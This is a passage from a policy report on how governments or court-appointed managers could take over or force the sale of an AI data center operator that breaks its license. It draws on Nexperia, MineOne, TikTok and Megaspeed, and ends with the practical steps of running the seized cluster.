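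Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, concluded that Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, was moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled. Karremans also believed there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had moved, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament.

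Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The next day some of Nexperia's directors began a legally separate case at the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes over how companies are run.

| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Began | September 30, 2025 | October 1, 2025; extended October 7 |
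| Aim | Protect Europe's supply of chips | Protect the company |
| Powers | The minister could block or reverse harmful decisions | The court suspended Zhang, added a director with the deciding vote and put all shares but one under an administrator |
| Status in November 2026 | Suspended since November 19, 2025 | In force |

Karremans told parliament that his order was not a takeover, although many news reports described it as one. He was right in the sense that the order gave him a veto over decisions but no power to replace managers. The court's measures did transfer control. They worked much like the German trusteeships, except that a court supervised them and Nexperia's existing executives did most of the managing, including the finance chief, Stefan Tilger, who became interim chief executive.

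Yuching, a Wingtech subsidiary, still owns the shares. The court left Yuching in control of one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information, according to the court's notice, Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. A data center order could do the same so that the owner could see what the trustee was doing with its property, though the authority might need to withhold security details and tenants' secrets.

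In *Nexperia*, the Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang before hearing his side, which it had never done before, according to Hennis (2025). It then held an emergency hearing within a week. At Rikers Island, fourteen months passed between the contempt finding and the manager's appointment. The Dutch case moved faster partly because Nexperia's directors brought it and knew what was happening inside the company. A data center law could give an operator's executives the same right to ask for a trustee.

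### How the company split

On October 4, 2025, China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers needed licenses, and the delays caused shortages that forced Honda and other carmakers to halt some production. China began allowing exports again after Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met. Karremans then suspended his order, saying that the suspension would help the talks with China and that Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that had alarmed him. The company still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between sites.

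Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked whether Karremans had foreseen China's reaction. According to the chamber's record, a speaker for Volt, a small pro-European party, accepted that Karremans had needed to act but compared him to a driver who accelerated without updating the navigation.

The export restrictions eased, but Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese units had already split. Nexperia (2026) accuses the managers of its Chinese units of ignoring instructions, refusing to pay other parts of the company, opening unauthorized bank accounts and taking the corporate seals, which Chinese companies use to authorize documents. The Chinese unit says headquarters stopped supplying it with wafers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Both accounts could be true, since headquarters would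 have little reason to ship wafers to a unit that wouldn't pay for them.

Wingtech also alleges that the Dutch side shut down computer systems and refused to give its auditors financial data, according to *Chinese court accepts Wingtech lawsuit to restore control of Nexperia assets* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. If this is true, each side used what it controlled against the other. The Chinese units had the packaging plants and corporate seals, while headquarters had the wafers and computers.

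In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber upheld its measures and ordered an investigation. It found valid reasons to doubt how Zhang had run the company but has not yet ruled that there was mismanagement. Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan, China, in May, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. The Dongguan court then froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). Nobody can sell or restructure those stakes before then unless the court lifts the freeze.

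This makes a settlement harder. The court-appointed managers had proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese business while outside investors took a majority of the rest. Wingtech rejected the proposal as expropriation, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). In early November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese units for an estimated $2 billion. A Dutch court also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

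On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia, withdraw certain claims in China and refrain from enforcing a recent Chinese court order. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, so a manager in Dongguan who obeys the Dutch court could break Chinese law.

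The Dutch interventions seem to have kept Nexperia's European factories and technology in Europe, although the best evidence for this comes from Karremans, who had his own decision to defend. The interventions did not keep the company together. By August the Chinese unit was testing wafers from local suppliers, so it may soon no longer need the European factories.

It is hard to say how much of the split resulted from the change of control, because the Chinese government and courts sided with Wingtech. A parent without government support would have found it harder to resist. But a data center that loses its parent's software could stop serving customers the same day, whereas a chipmaker's customers can draw on stocks for a while after wafer shipments stop.

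### Hold-separate trustees

Under merger law, a competition authority can require a parent company to hold a business separate even if the business still needs the parent. It can do this when it orders the parent to sell the business or while it is deciding whether to allow a merger. An independent manager runs the business in its own interest, and a trustee checks that the parent does not interfere, take confidential information or let the business decline before a sale. The roles and titles vary between countries, and one person may do both jobs.

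For example, Illumina, an American maker of DNA-sequencing machines, bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests, in August 2021, before the European Commission had finished reviewing the deal. Two months later the Commission ordered Illumina to keep Grail separate under an independent manager. Illumina had to continue financing Grail, which also relied on Illumina's machines, and the two companies had to deal with each other on normal commercial terms.

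The trustee of Gazprom Germania lacked this. The Commission could make Illumina keep paying because Illumina did business in Europe and risked large fines. The arrangement ended in June 2024, when Illumina spun Grail off with more than $900 million of funding. That September the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had never had the power to review the merger. By then Illumina had funded Grail for almost three years, so a hold-separate order can be very expensive for an owner that later wins its case.

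An owner under a hold-separate order often has some reason to cooperate, because a healthy business should sell for more. But an operator that expects to lose its data center may prefer to move its best engineers and customers to its other sites. The trustee would therefore need the power from the first day to block such moves. The order should also stop the owner from seeing tenants' data, particularly if the owner competes with them.

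### If the operator is a stand-alone company

Suppose the operator of the example facility is an independent company whose only business is running data centers. The authority gets an order giving a trustee all the shareholders' votes. The trustee elects a new board, which secures the passwords and administrator accounts and then dismisses the executives who ignored the authority. The board also lets the inspectors in and stops the work that breaks the license conditions, perhaps with little disruption to the other tenants.

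The trustee would avoid several of a receiver's problems. The operator still holds the license, so it doesn't need a temporary one. The staff who manage the control software from another state already work for the company, so the new board can instruct them without the court filings a receiver would need to make in that state. The landlord, the chip owner and the tenants keep dealing with the company that signed their contracts.

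But the trustee would bring no money, and no freeze would hold off the chip owner's lenders or keep the main tenant from leaving. If fines had nearly bankrupted the operator, the new board would face the same unpaid bills. Trusteeship would suit a solvent company with bad leaders better than one running out of money.

A trusteeship would also work badly if the owner was the company's most important engineer. A founder could resign after losing his votes and invite his colleagues to join him elsewhere. The authority could offer the remaining staff bonuses to stay, as the FDIC did at Silicon Valley Bank.

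### If the operator is part of a global cloud provider

Now suppose the operator is a small subsidiary of a global cloud provider and employs the technicians and security guards at the site. The parent writes the control software, manages the administrator accounts, buys the spare parts, signs the customers' contracts and collects their payments. Oracle's position at Abilene is closer to this case.

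The trustee could replace the subsidiary's whole board within a day and still be unable to start a computing job. The parent could close the accounts, stop sending money and move its customers to other data centers. It might not have to break a contract to do so, because the subsidiary may never have needed a written promise of support from its parent. The trustee would control the building's staff and little else, and would probably get less cooperation than Nexperia's managers got from Dongguan. If the site were a department of the parent rather than a separate company, the trustee would have no separate shares to vote.

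The authority could instead seek the voting rights in the parent company. This would work technically, but a court would have good reason to refuse, because it would put an outsider in charge of a worldwide business over a breach at one 100-megawatt site.

A hold-separate order would be more proportionate. It could require the parent to keep providing software, staff support and funding at the usual price while an independent manager decides which jobs may run. An American parent could not easily dismiss the order as Wingtech dismissed the Amsterdam ruling, because a US court could fine it, seize its property or jail executives who disobeyed. But the parent's engineers would still know far more than the trustee and could plausibly blame a slow repair on a technical fault. With a foreign parent, the authority could face the same stalemate as the Dutch court.

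The authority would do better to settle this before it issues a license. It could require the cloud provider to put the site in a separate company with its own technical staff and customer contracts, and enough cash to operate for several months. The parent would also have to promise in writing to support that company for a year after a trustee arrived. These conditions would make the site more expensive to run, since cloud providers save money by sharing engineers and software across many locations. A provider might accept the expense for one very large data center, but probably not for every site it owns.

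## Forced sale to a compliant operator

A forced sale removes the owner permanently, whereas under a trusteeship the old owner keeps its shares and can wait to get its votes back, as Rosneft is doing in Germany. A private buyer pays for the business and takes on its problems, so the government doesn't have to run it. But a sale takes months and requires a suitable buyer who wants the business and can run it without the seller's help.

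### The steps of a forced sale

The authority first issues an order defining what the owner must sell. The US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, reviewed the sales it had required in merger cases from 2006 to 2012. Every sale of a complete, running business preserved competition, but only about 70% of sales of selected assets did. At the example facility, a buyer that got the customer contracts without the administrator accounts could not serve any customers.

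The order also sets a deadline. In merger cases, the European Commission usually gives a company about six months to sign a sale and another three to complete it. Until the sale closes, the owner still has the business and could strip its assets or copy anything valuable, so the order needs interim safeguards like those that kept Grail separate from Illumina.

The owner normally finds the buyer and negotiates the price, but the authority can reject the buyer. The European Commission asks whether a buyer is independent of the seller, has the money, skill and incentive to run the business, and would create a new competition problem. A licensing authority would also have to accept the buyer as a compliant operator, and should issue the buyer's license before the sale closes.

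If the owner misses the deadline, a trustee can take over the sale. In European merger cases, the trustee typically has three months and can sell without a minimum price. An owner that stalls therefore loses its choice of buyer and its right to refuse a low offer. Without a trustee, the authority can only fine the owner, extend the deadline or close the site.

### Why the price is low

An owner under a forced-sale order can't reject a poor offer and wait a year for a better one, as an ordinary seller can. Bidders who know the deadline can hold back until it is close and then offer less. For this reason, the European Commission usually leaves the deadline out of the public version of its merger decisions.

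Buyers also need time to inspect the data center. They would want to test the network and cooling, read the tenants' contracts and find out how much of the control software they could keep using. Some of this information is confidential, especially from bidders that compete with a tenant. A bidder that cannot check something will usually assume the worst and lower its offer.

A short list of approved buyers lowers the price further. Suppose the operator's business is worth between $200 million and $400 million to each bidder, with every value equally likely. The authority holds an auction in which the price rises until only one bidder is left, so the winner pays about the most the runner-up would have paid. With *n* bidders, the average price is $200 million plus (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the $200 million range.

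| Approved bidders | Average price |
|---|---|
| 10 | $364 million |
| 5 | $333 million |
| 3 | $300 million |
| 2 | $267 million |

Cutting the list from ten bidders to two costs the owner about $97 million in this example, even though the business is the same. With only one bidder, the price depends on how low the seller is willing to go, and a trustee with no minimum price might have to accept a token amount.

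In practice, the asset's worth to different bidders also tends to rise and fall together. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1992 that the best users of a specialized asset are usually other companies in the same industry, which are often short of money at the same time as the seller. The asset may then go to an outsider that values it less. This is a small problem for data centers while demand for computing power is strong, but it would be a large one in a downturn, when a struggling operator might also be more tempted to skimp on compliance.

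Competition law can rule out the most capable bidders. The large cloud providers could take over a big AI data center most easily, but they already have a lot of the market, and the Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Large deals also normally have to wait 30 days while US regulators examine them. Merger law has a defense for buying a failing company, but it would not help much if the seller were solvent and had only broken its license.

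Bank law is more flexible because its cap on growth by merger has an exception for failing banks. That exception allowed JPMorgan Chase to buy First Republic Bank in May 2023, even though JPMorgan already held more than 10% of US deposits. A data center statute could include a similar exception, but the authority would then be fixing a safety problem by making the largest companies larger. Competition regulators would probably have little reason to object to the sale of a single 100-megawatt site. They would have more reason if the site were as large as Colossus 2, or if the buyer were the main tenant's chief rival.

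### MineOne, the data center near a missile base

The nearest precedent at a computing site is a cryptocurrency mine in Cheyenne, Wyoming. In June 2022 MineOne, a majority Chinese-owned company, bought 12 acres within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles. The company filled the site with mining machines. Microsoft, which has data centers nearby, reported the mine to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), according to a New York Times story cited by Data Center Dynamics. CFIUS is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

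President Biden ordered MineOne to sell its property on May 13, 2024. This was the first time a president had blocked a real-estate deal, according to Morrison Foerster's *President Biden Orders Cryptocurrency Miner to Divest Property Near Missile Base*. Biden's findings, in the Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads* (2024), mention both the owner and the machines, some of which were foreign-made and could potentially help with espionage. CFIUS had concluded that no negotiated agreement with MineOne would remove the risk.

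The order gave MineOne 120 days to sell the land and 90 days to remove everything it had put there, including buildings and utility connections. MineOne immediately lost all physical and remote access to the site, except what it needed to carry out the order. It had to report its progress to CFIUS every week and notify it within 24 hours of any loan default that might interfere with the sale. Government employees could inspect MineOne's records and computer systems and interview its staff.

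MineOne also had to notify CFIUS of its intended buyer and wait ten business days for any objection. CFIUS could consider whether the buyer was American and whether it had business, family or employment ties to MineOne. This would stop an owner from keeping control by selling to a friend. However, the order did not provide for a trustee to sell the site if MineOne failed to.

MineOne agreed to sell the site near the base five days before the order. Its *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024) with CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner based in Nevada, is dated May 8 and also covers an undeveloped site across town called Campstool. The two companies renegotiated after the order, according to CleanSpark's *Form 8-K* (2024).

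| | May 8 agreement | May 29 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Site near the base | $11.25 million | $11.25 million |
| Campstool | $7.5 million | $11.25 million |
| Possible later payment | Up to $13.75 million | None |
| Total | $18.75 million to $32.5 million | $22.5 million |

The guaranteed price rose by $3.75 million, while the maximum price fell by $10 million. It is hard to say whether the order made MineOne worse off on price, because the later payment might never have come due. The companies had also negotiated the first price while CFIUS was investigating, so it may already have included a discount. The clearer loss was the buildings and equipment, which the May 29 agreement for the site near the base excluded from the sale.

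The local economic development organization had kept a right of first refusal when it sold MineOne the land, so it could buy the land back before anyone else. Its chief executive, Betsey Hale, planned to recommend doing so, according to CoStar News' *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs*. CleanSpark said it was working toward "a satisfactory closing" and eventually acquired the site.

Bison Blockchain, a Wyoming company that had won the original bid for the electricity, asked a federal court to freeze the proceeds of the sale. It had been suing MineOne and related companies for $22 million since May 2023, saying they had pushed it out of the project. Bison also said MineOne had falsely told CleanSpark that there was no litigation over the property, according to The Energy Mag's *Bison Seeks to Freeze MineOne’s Proceeds from Wyoming Sales* (2024). The case settled in October 2024, and Bison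 received $4.1 million of the $15.5 million available from the sale, according to Wolfson's *Wyoming Bitcoin Company Gets $4.1 Million In Chinese Crypto Mine Settlement* (2024).

CleanSpark completed its purchase of Campstool by August 1, according to PrivSource's *CleanSpark Acquires Cheyenne Bitcoin Mining Site in Wyoming* (2024). On September 17, it announced its CFIUS-approved purchase of the site near the base, according to Jean's *Former Chinese Crypto Mine Near Cheyenne Air Force Base* (2024). The 120-day deadline had passed a week earlier, but CFIUS could extend it, and the sale may have closed before the announcement.

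The order achieved its main purpose, since MineOne left and an American company took over the land. But it failed to keep a data center running, because there was none left to run. CleanSpark was still building at both sites on September 30, according to company text on Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, so the site near the base did no computing for at least four and a half months. Nobody suffered much, because Bitcoin miners compete to do interchangeable work and a miner elsewhere can do it instead, but an AI data center's tenants would have suffered more.

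CleanSpark was mostly buying access to electricity. It paid $22.5 million for two sites with a combined 75 megawatts of power, or $300,000 per megawatt. At that rate, the land and power for a 100-megawatt data center would sell for $30 million. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Abilene is about $38 million per megawatt, or $3.8 billion for 100 megawatts. The owner could sell the chips separately, but an order to empty the site before selling it would still waste a great deal of value.

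The sale may not have solved the equipment problem either. Sean Murphy, a former Bison employee who lost out in the deal, told Wolfson that CleanSpark had bought Chinese mining computers for the project. "Everything that was sent packing is now all coming back," he said. CleanSpark did not respond to Wolfson's request for comment. If Murphy is right, an authority approving a buyer should look at what equipment the buyer plans to install as well as who owns the buyer.

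### TikTok and the algorithm

TikTok, by contrast, kept running almost without interruption through its sale, but it is much less clear that its old owner gave up control.

In April 2024 Congress passed a law against apps controlled by foreign adversaries, aimed at TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. ByteDance had 270 days, until January 19, 2025, to sell the US business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok could be fined up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million US users, so a company that served all of them could be fined up to about $850 billion.

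Under the law, a sale qualified only if the president determined that a foreign adversary would no longer control the app. The sale also had to rule out any continuing operational relationship with ByteDance, including "cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The algorithm chooses which videos each user sees, so members of Congress worried that China could use it to influence Americans.

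TikTok sued, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025. TikTok shut down in the United States on the evening of January 18 and came back the next day, after President-elect Trump promised not to punish the companies that supported it.

Congress had allowed one extension of up to 90 days, if the president certified that a sale was well advanced and binding agreements were in place. Trump did not certify this. On January 20, he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause by another 75 days in April and 90 in June, and in September he extended it to December. On September 25, he approved the outline of a deal and allowed 120 more days to complete it. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, 638 days after the law was signed.

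The delays had several causes. China restricts exports of recommendation algorithms, so ByteDance needed its government's permission to sell. A deal seemed close in April 2025, but China withheld its approval after Trump announced new tariffs. The penalty was also hard to use because a ban would have harmed customers as well as the owner, as closing a data center would.

The new company is a joint venture. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15%, and other new investors own 5%. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors own 30.1%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. Four of the seven directors are American.

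| Part of the US business | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| User data | The joint venture, with Oracle storing the data |
| Content moderation | The joint venture |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance licenses it; the joint venture retrains it on US data, and Oracle hosts it |
| Advertising, online shopping and marketing | TikTok companies that remain under ByteDance |

Control over data and moderation seems to have changed. If the joint venture uses its powers, someone in Beijing can no longer simply look up an American user's data or remove a video. It is less clear whether control over the algorithm has changed. Retraining changes what the algorithm recommends, but the joint venture starts from ByteDance's design and may need ByteDance's engineers to improve it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, warned in September 2025 that relying on ByteDance's algorithm could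 leave room for Chinese influence.

ByteDance also kept the parts of the business that earn most of the money, which makes the price difficult to judge. Vice President JD Vance valued the US company at about $14 billion, while an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush had estimated $30 billion to $40 billion even without the algorithm. The deadline and the political limits on who could buy may explain some of the gap, but ByteDance was also selling less than the analyst had assumed.

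A data center's control software could cause the same difficulty. If the operator sells its business but only licenses the software to the buyer and keeps writing the updates, the buyer would depend on the company that broke the rules. The authority should require a copy of the source code, a license that the seller cannot cancel, and a date by which the buyer must manage without the seller's engineers. If the seller can't offer this, the buyer should bring its own software, even if the changeover interrupts service.

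### Pennsylvania can order a company to buy

Unlike MineOne and TikTok, a small water company with rusty pipes and unpaid bills may have no willing buyer. Pennsylvania therefore gave its Public Utility Commission power over the buyer as well as the seller. Under section 529 of the state's public utility code (66 Pa.C.S. 529), the commission can order a capable utility to acquire a failing water or sewer company.

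The failing company can have at most 1,200 customer connections. The buyer must already provide the same type of service to at least 4,000, must provide it well and must not be an affiliate of the seller, though a smaller utility can volunteer. After a hearing, the commission has to find that:

- the small company is breaking standards that affect its service;
- it has failed to obey an order about its service within a reasonable time;
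- nobody can reasonably expect it to provide adequate service in future;
- the alternatives are impractical or too expensive;
- the buyer has the money, management and technical skill to take over;
- the purchase will not unreasonably raise rates for the buyer's existing customers.

The alternatives include new management, a contract with another operator, a receiver, a merger and a sale to a local government. The commission must discuss them with the company and give it time to investigate. This makes the process slow, but the commission can appoint a receiver to protect customers in the meantime.

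The two companies first try to agree on a price, which the commission must find reasonable. If they can't agree, or the commission rejects their price, the buyer acquires the company through eminent domain, the legal procedure for taking private property and paying for it. The owner's compensation is therefore based on the property's value rather than a single bidder's last-minute offer.

The buyer recovers its costs from customers. The commission can let it charge the acquired company's customers separate rates for a while, so that the buyer's existing customers don't immediately pay to repair the acquired system. A related section of the code allows a buyer, under certain conditions, to earn a return on a price above the system's original cost less depreciation. Without this, a utility that paid more than that amount for a bad system would bear the excess itself and would fight orders to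 buy one.

The buyer also has to submit a plan for bringing the system up to standard. While it follows an approved plan, it has some protection from lawsuits and enforcement over problems it inherited. This protection would transfer well to data centers, because a compliant operator would be reluctant to buy a business if it immediately became responsible for the old operator's breaches.

The duty to buy would work badly for AI data centers. A water utility can recover the cost of a bad purchase over decades because it has a local monopoly and the commission sets its rates, but an AI data center's tenants can leave if the buyer raises its prices. A cloud company forced to buy a troubled site would therefore take a loss, and it would probably sue. The license holders' common fund could cover the loss instead, and the authority could ask for volunteers before ordering anyone to buy.

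Section 529 also requires the commission to consider the buyer's own customers, which drafters of a new statute could easily overlook. A cloud provider that moved its best engineers to a seized data center might serve its existing customers worse, so the authority should ask about this before approving the purchase.

### How landlords replaced Megaspeed

A business can also change hands without any order to sell. In Malaysia, data center landlords have been removing a tenant that the United States suspects of smuggling chips.

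Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The US government has been investigating whether it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025, and again in November 2026, that inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no illicit transfers, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

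Megaspeed's largest site was at Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. In a February 2026 letter, Bridge told its lenders that Zenlayer, a Los Angeles cloud provider, had taken over all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed. The letter gave no reason, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (April 2026).

Bridge had strong financial reasons to act. It had recently borrowed $2.8 billion and wanted billions more, and lenders want tenants who will reliably pay rent. Its US bank lenders still tightened their loan documents to protect themselves against possible violations of US law.

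After the United States put Megaspeed and several subsidiaries on a trade blacklist in November, a second landlord, DayOne, told lenders it would end its contracts with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, within 90 days. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts. DayOne had put plans to sell shares in the United States on hold and would need to cut every link with Megaspeed to win investors back, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. The blacklist restricts what Megaspeed can buy but does not order landlords to evict it. Malaysia's investment agency also plans only to advise data centers against hosting the blacklisted companies, according to *DayOne Reportedly Cut Ties With Speedmatrix*.

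This takeover was faster and cheaper for governments than most of those in earlier sections, because no court had to appoint anyone, no agency had to find engineers and no taxpayer paid for electricity. But Zenlayer took over power capacity, which is different from taking over Megaspeed's machines. Malaysia's trade ministry said in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that Speedmatrix brings its own servers and chips into the buildings it rents.

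Nobody has publicly accounted for the chips, though Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Nvidia saw a vast number of servers at Bridge's facilities in the autumn of 2025, a few months before Megaspeed lost its place there. Free Malaysia Today's report left open where the servers would go, and Nvidia declined to say whether it had visited recently. In November 2026 Malaysia was still checking with its customs department whether any of Speedmatrix's chips had left the country. Singapore's police were investigating whether servers sent to Malaysia had been moved elsewhere, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

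An earlier warning sign came in late 2024, when US inspectors visiting a Megaspeed site in Malaysia reportedly found servers still sealed in shipping crates when they should have been running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). This doesn't prove that Megaspeed smuggled the chips, but an eviction could have made them harder to find, because inspectors had known which building to visit.

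The example facility is better suited to private replacement than the Malaysian sites, because its operator does not own the chips. The chip owner could dismiss the operator and hire another without moving the machines. It would want to do so if the alternative was closure, since it has loans to repay. The authority could make replacement easier by requiring, as a license condition, that the chip owner be able to end the operating contract after a serious breach.

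The new operator would still need working control software and the tenants' consent to any interruption, so the chip owner should choose that operator before giving notice. If the landlord evicted the chip owner instead, the owner would take the machines with it. The license should therefore require an inventory of the chips and notice to the authority before anyone moves them off the site.

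## Could a government or an appointed manager run an AI data center

Whoever takes over a working AI data center has to keep it running from the first hour. They must maintain the building, keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and train and serve the AI models. Few people can do all of this, and many of those who know the site best work for the company that has just lost control of it.

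### The building

Transformers step high-voltage electricity down for the machines. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until the generators start. Pumps push coolant through the servers. If the coolant stops, the chips overheat within minutes unless they shut themselves down first. Technicians replace broken cables, fans and drives.

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. If the example facility needs 15 guards, electricians and technicians on duty at all times, which is a guess, it needs about 75 employees for these jobs. Hospitals, factories and ordinary data centers employ people with similar skills, and several companies run data center buildings under contract.

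At the example facility, the landlord probably already employs many of these people. The landlord has broken no rule, so a new manager could leave them in their jobs and keep paying the rent.

### The computing cluster

Training a large model divides one calculation among thousands of chips, which exchange results every few seconds. A single broken chip can halt the whole job. Engineers therefore regularly save a copy of the work, called a checkpoint, and restart from it after a failure.

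*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports how often training jobs are interrupted at Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of them. With 100,000 chips, Meta's engineers found that a failure occurred every 18 minutes.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster in South Korea, with 504 chips in 63 servers. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days.

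The example facility could hold about 50,000 chips if each uses two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At eight chips per server, that is 6,250 servers. The table applies each failure rate to a single training job that uses the whole site.

| Failure rate taken from | Failures per day | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's job on 32,000 chips | 14 | 100 minutes |
| Lablup's 504 chips | 31 | 47 minutes |
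| Meta's figure for 100,000 chips | 40 | 36 minutes |

These estimates assume that failures rise in proportion to the number of servers. Smaller jobs would each fail less often, but the staff would have just as many broken machines to deal with.

Software handles most of these failures. Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, and their diagnostic tool correctly identified the bad server 97.8% of the time. On Lablup's cluster, software repeatedly restarted failed jobs, usually about 11 minutes apart. There were only 12 series of these retries, but a third of them ended with the job running again, compared with an eighth of manual recoveries. Good automation therefore gives a new manager much of the old team's skill. But the automation is part of the control software, which the operator may own and run from somewhere else.

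The harder faults need experienced people. Some of Meta's chips produced wrong answers without reporting an error. Engineers traced 37 interruptions from this and similar faults to seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days. Other faults only slow the machines down. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that lets chips communicate, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average.

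Much of what engineers need to know is also specific to the site. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times engineers kept a server out of a job. Someone who had worked there for a month would know to avoid those three, while a newcomer would have to find out. The cluster also had a storage problem that showed up with about 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. Five organizations, including the storage supplier and Nvidia's Korean branch, shared their monitoring data to diagnose it.

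Some repairs also require the manufacturer. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware faults, cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures requiring help from the vendor. If that rate applied to servers, 125 to 310 would fail at the example facility each month.

If six cluster engineers were on duty at a time, again a guess, the team would need about 30 people. Only cloud companies, AI developers, supercomputing centers and a few specialist firms employ such engineers, so a government would struggle to recruit even 30 directly. In several British departments, more than half of the cybersecurity jobs were vacant in 2023–24, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025), and a cluster team needs other skills as well.

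### The AI work

A training run also needs researchers who choose the data, change the code and decide whether an unexpected result is a bug or a real finding. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes engineers who keep adding new code during runs that last for months. A manager who took over such a run would be doing research, and probably only the developer or one of its rivals could do it well.

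Serving a finished model is easier than training one. The model no longer changes, and the developer can run several copies, so one broken server interrupts only some users. The manager would still need the weights, the serving software and someone who could tell whether the answers had become worse.

At the example facility, the tenants do the AI work, so the new manager only has to rent them working machines. If the authority wants to stop a particular job, the manager also has to find it, which can be hard without the customers' code and data.

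### The first hour

If a court gives a new manager control of the example facility's operator, the manager should have two teams in place at the moment of takeover, one at the site and one at the office in another state from which the operator manages its control software. If only the site team arrived on time, someone at the other office could lock it out of that software.

At the site, the landlord's guards check the order and let the team in. The operator's staff keep working, but nobody may remove equipment or restart a server without permission. The team should not unplug the connection to the other state, because the remote software may check passwords and assign work. Without that software, jobs already running might continue, but a job that failed might not restart. At the rates in the table, a job using the whole site would on average fail within two hours.

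Next, the manager needs the administrator credentials, which are the passwords, devices and codes used to control the machines. It needs its own accounts on the servers, storage, network and the system that controls who can log in. It should create these before removing the operator's accounts, some of which are used by programs that restart failed jobs automatically.

Removing old accounts is easy to get wrong. South Korean auditors found that about 3,000 retired contract teachers could still log in to an education system, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hackers breach all tested public-sector systems in Korean audit board's simulated cyberattack* (2026). The office that employed them was not linked to a system that could help cancel accounts when people leave.

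The manager must also find the encryption keys that make stored data readable. A server may fetch its key from another computer when it starts. If the operator controls that computer, restarting a working server could leave its data unreadable. The manager therefore needs a tested copy of the operator's keys before any planned restart. The tenants should keep their own keys, because the manager can maintain the machines without reading the tenants' data.

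The manager would need to protect model weights within minutes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter uses two bytes. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, someone could copy it out of the building in less than three minutes. If the manager limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to one gigabit per second, the same copy would take about four and a half hours. That might give the team time to notice, but the limit would also slow a tenant moving its own data for a good reason.

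### The first week

By Tuesday the manager should have offered the staff extra pay to stay. If the 30 cluster engineers earn $400,000 a year each, paying them one and a half times that rate for six months would cost an extra $3 million, about what the larger Colossus 1 site reportedly earns in rent in two hours. Money may not be enough, however, if the engineers expect to return to the old operator afterwards.

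The manager then has to call the companies that supplied the chips, network and storage. They provide support under contracts with the operator and may want to see the court order before they speak to anyone else. The manager also has to check each software license, because some expire or forbid a transfer, and some programs stop working if they cannot contact the supplier's server. The operator's own control software may have no license, because the operator never expected anyone else to run it.

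The manager can also use this week to list the jobs and ask each tenant what it is running. If the authority has forbidden the main tenant's training run, the engineers can stop it, preserve a checkpoint as evidence and restrict access to that checkpoint. The other tenants can continue their work.

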